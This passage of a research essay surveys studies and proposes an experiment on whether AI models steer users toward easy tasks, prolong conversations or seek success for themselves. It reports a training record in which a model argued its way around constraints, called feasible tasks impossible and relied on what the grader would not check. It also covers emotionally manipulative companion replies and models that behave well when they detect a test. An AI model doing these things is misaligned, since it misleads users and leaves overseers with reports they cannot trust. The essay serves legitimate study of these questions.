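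The researchers built 3,147 checks from messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, some of which they rewrote. The lowest violation rate among the models fell from 27.2% in April 2026 to 13.8% in September. Grok models went from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, while the rates of three Claude Opus models hardly changed between February and September. These figures cover all nine rules, and the rule on hooks wasn't among the three that models broke most often. Those three concerned hiding that they were AIs, replacing human relationships, and flattery. The rates also overstate how common violations are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

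If models kept people talking because they had worked out that this would bring them more tasks, more reasoning might increase the behavior. Huang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with four amounts of reasoning, from none to 10,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and its overall violation rate stayed between 30.8% and 31.6%. This looks more like a set of habits than a strategy, though a result for hooks alone would be more informative.

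*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tend to continue for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expresses romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresents its own sentience. Lonely people may both invite such messages and stay longer, so these correlations don't establish that the messages kept anyone talking, let alone that the chatbot sent them for that purpose.

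Companies have their own reasons to keep people talking. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) accuses AI companies of using social dark patterns, which are designs that exploit people's emotions to keep them using a product longer. For example, a companion app might respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or by hinting at something it was about to say. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment that tests whether these responses increase engagement, and whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment is responsible. The researchers reasoned that if people stay longer without enjoying it more, the tactic is influencing them without benefiting them.

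If a model pleads with departing users because a company told it to, the pleading isn't evidence that the model has a drive of its own. A company can also produce this behavior without instructions, by rewarding the model during training for how long people stay. To find a drive the company didn't intend, researchers would have to test the same model without the company's instructions and examine what its training rewarded. They could then see whether the model tries harder to continue the conversation when more requests are likely to follow.

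An AI that has a drive to complete many instructions should finish the current one quickly and ask for another. It would gain nothing from prolonging a conversation about loneliness, unless it counted each reply as a completed task. Offers of further work, like the teasers that OpenAI cut back, would fit such a drive better than prolonged conversations do, though raters' preferences could also explain those offers.

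### What models choose when they can

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) let 20 models choose between tasks and then made them do the tasks they chose. This is better than asking models what they like, because a model's stated preferences may differ from what it picks when it has to do the work.

In the first experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 80 or 160 items. Some tasks were tedious, like converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues or metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The gap was wider in more capable models. Among those trained to reason at length, this was partly because they chose longer creative tasks.

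Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but an agent that only wanted to succeed might behave similarly. Suppose a model converts each temperature correctly 99.5% of the time. It will get a list of 80 entirely right about 67% of the time, but a list of 160 only about 45%. A metaphor has no single right answer, so lengthening a list of metaphors adds little risk. The agent would prefer the shorter list of temperatures but have no reason to avoid the longer list of metaphors.

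More capable models avoided the long, tedious lists more often. This counts against this explanation, because those models make fewer mistakes and so should gain less by choosing short lists. Researchers could check by measuring whether each model's choices vary with its own error rate.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had created some of the questions by letting models write whatever they wanted, then composing questions that this writing would answer well. Nearly every model preferred these to any category of real question. The models also liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgments.

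Two further results come closer to showing a preference for easy success. Models preferred questions that they could answer very helpfully, and avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. An agent that wanted satisfied users would have the same preferences. In the online shop, it might prefer building the refund button to looking for a fault that the programmer had caused. But safety training might also make models wary of upsetting people, and the estimates depend on labels that the models gave the questions and often disagreed about.

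When models chose between professional assignments, they favored scientific and technical work over real estate and retail. They agreed less with one another about assignments than about questions. A drive to complete tasks probably wouldn't by itself make models dislike real estate work, unless they are worse at it.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models an exercise from cognitive science in which participants set their own goals and learn how to achieve them. People explored gradually and differed from one another in what they tried. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. An agent that valued only success would repeat a solution that worked, but so would an agent that was bad at exploring.

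In all these experiments, the researchers invited the model to choose. A model could show a preference when asked to choose and still never act on it once it has an instruction. No published study appears to have directly tested whether models steer users toward tasks the models are more likely to complete.

During Anthropic's training of Mythos 5, a monitoring model flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes because Mythos 5 had recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes, or roughly one in 200 or 300 of all episodes, it invented an excuse to give up. For example, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. A model that convinces itself a task is impossible could give a programmer the same slanted account.

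A larger share of the flagged episodes, 42.1%, involved reasoning that the tests wouldn't check something. In one, the model reasoned that restarting a program broke the rules but that only the final file would count toward its grade. An agent that wanted the instruction fulfilled would have no reason to care what the grader checked. These episodes better fit a fitness-seeker, or an AI that has come to think the task is whatever the tests measure.

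### Whether preferences last

The models' choices in Wang's experiments were fairly consistent. A model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. More capable models were more consistent and had stronger preferences. The prompts didn't supply these preferences, so models seem to bring them to each new conversation. Wang and colleagues also doubt that developers trained models to have them, because training often rewards models for doing tedious work. But these are preferences for certain kinds of work, and a model that likes working with metaphors may have no wish to control what people ask for.

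*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers recorded which tasks each model chose and trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict those choices from the model's internal activity. The probe found a direction in that activity that represents how favorably the model rates a task. In Gemma, strengthening or weakening activity along this direction while the model read a task's description had a large effect on which task it then completed.

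The signal is therefore one cause of the choice, at least in Gemma. But the preferences also depended on the persona, the character the model was playing. That makes them less fixed than a completion drive, which is supposed to be present under every prompt. Such a drive could still exist alongside these preferences. Researchers could look for it by giving a model tasks that differ only in how likely the model is to succeed, and checking whether the same signal rises for the easier ones under every persona.

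### A direct test of steering

A proposed experiment, described here with invented numbers, applies the earlier check on difficulty estimates to advice about which job to do. A user asks a model which of two jobs to choose for the coming week. The model learns that the success rate is 50% on the hard job and 95% on the easy one. The hard job is worth 25 points to the user and the easy one 10, so on average the hard job brings 12.5 points and the easy one 9.5. The model will do the chosen job itself in half the conversations, and a different model with the same success rates will do it in the other half.

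An adviser that cares only about the user should recommend the hard job in both cases. One that cares about its own successes should lean toward the easy job when it will be doing the work. The basic measure of steering is:

S = P(recommends easy | it will do the job) − P(recommends easy | another model will do it)

A model might also be modest about its own work, whether or not it has anything to gain. To measure this, researchers could repeat the experiment with users who have already made a choice they can't change, and who only want an opinion on it. The model's answer then can't affect which job anyone does. Suppose it favors the easy job at these rates:

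| | It will do the job | Another model will |
|---|---|---|
| Its advice can decide the job | 40% | 22% |
| The user has already decided | 26% | 21% |

The difference between the columns is 18 percentage points when the advice matters and 5 when it doesn't. Modesty could explain the 5 points, which would leave 13 points attributable to the model's stake in the decision. Researchers would need up to about 3,100 conversations in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points after this subtraction. The total of up to about 12,400 conversations is far smaller than the 100,000 trials in the shutdown study.

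The model's dislike of tedious work could also affect its advice, so the easy job should be the tedious one, as in the earlier tests. That dislike would then push the model toward the hard job, while a wish to succeed would push it toward the easy one.

An adviser can slant its account with true examples, as described earlier, so its recommendation may not reveal everything. Researchers could give the model a record of six similar jobs, three successful and three failed, and count how many of each it mentions. An adviser that mentioned only the failures could recommend the hard job, and few people would follow the recommendation.

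An AI that wants people's instructions fulfilled by any system would steer without showing any difference between the columns, because it would recommend the easy job whoever was going to do it. To detect this, researchers could raise the value of the hard job from 25 points to 40. An adviser that serves the user should then recommend the hard job almost every time, while one that only values instructions being fulfilled would still prefer the easy job. A model that gives cautious advice out of habit might also keep recommending the easy job, so researchers would need to give the model an unfamiliar way to influence the choice as well, like the report-length rule described earlier.

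The same design can test how far into the future an AI's goal extends. In some conversations, the model would do the next job immediately. In others, a fresh copy with no memory of the conversation would do it a week later. An AI that wants reward for the current episode would try to influence its instructions in the first case if it thought both jobs belonged to that episode, but probably not in the second. An AI that counts any copy's future success as its own would try in both cases.

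Because a model might behave well when it detects signs of a test, researchers would have to run the comparison in ordinary conversations where a coding agent helps its user decide what to do next.
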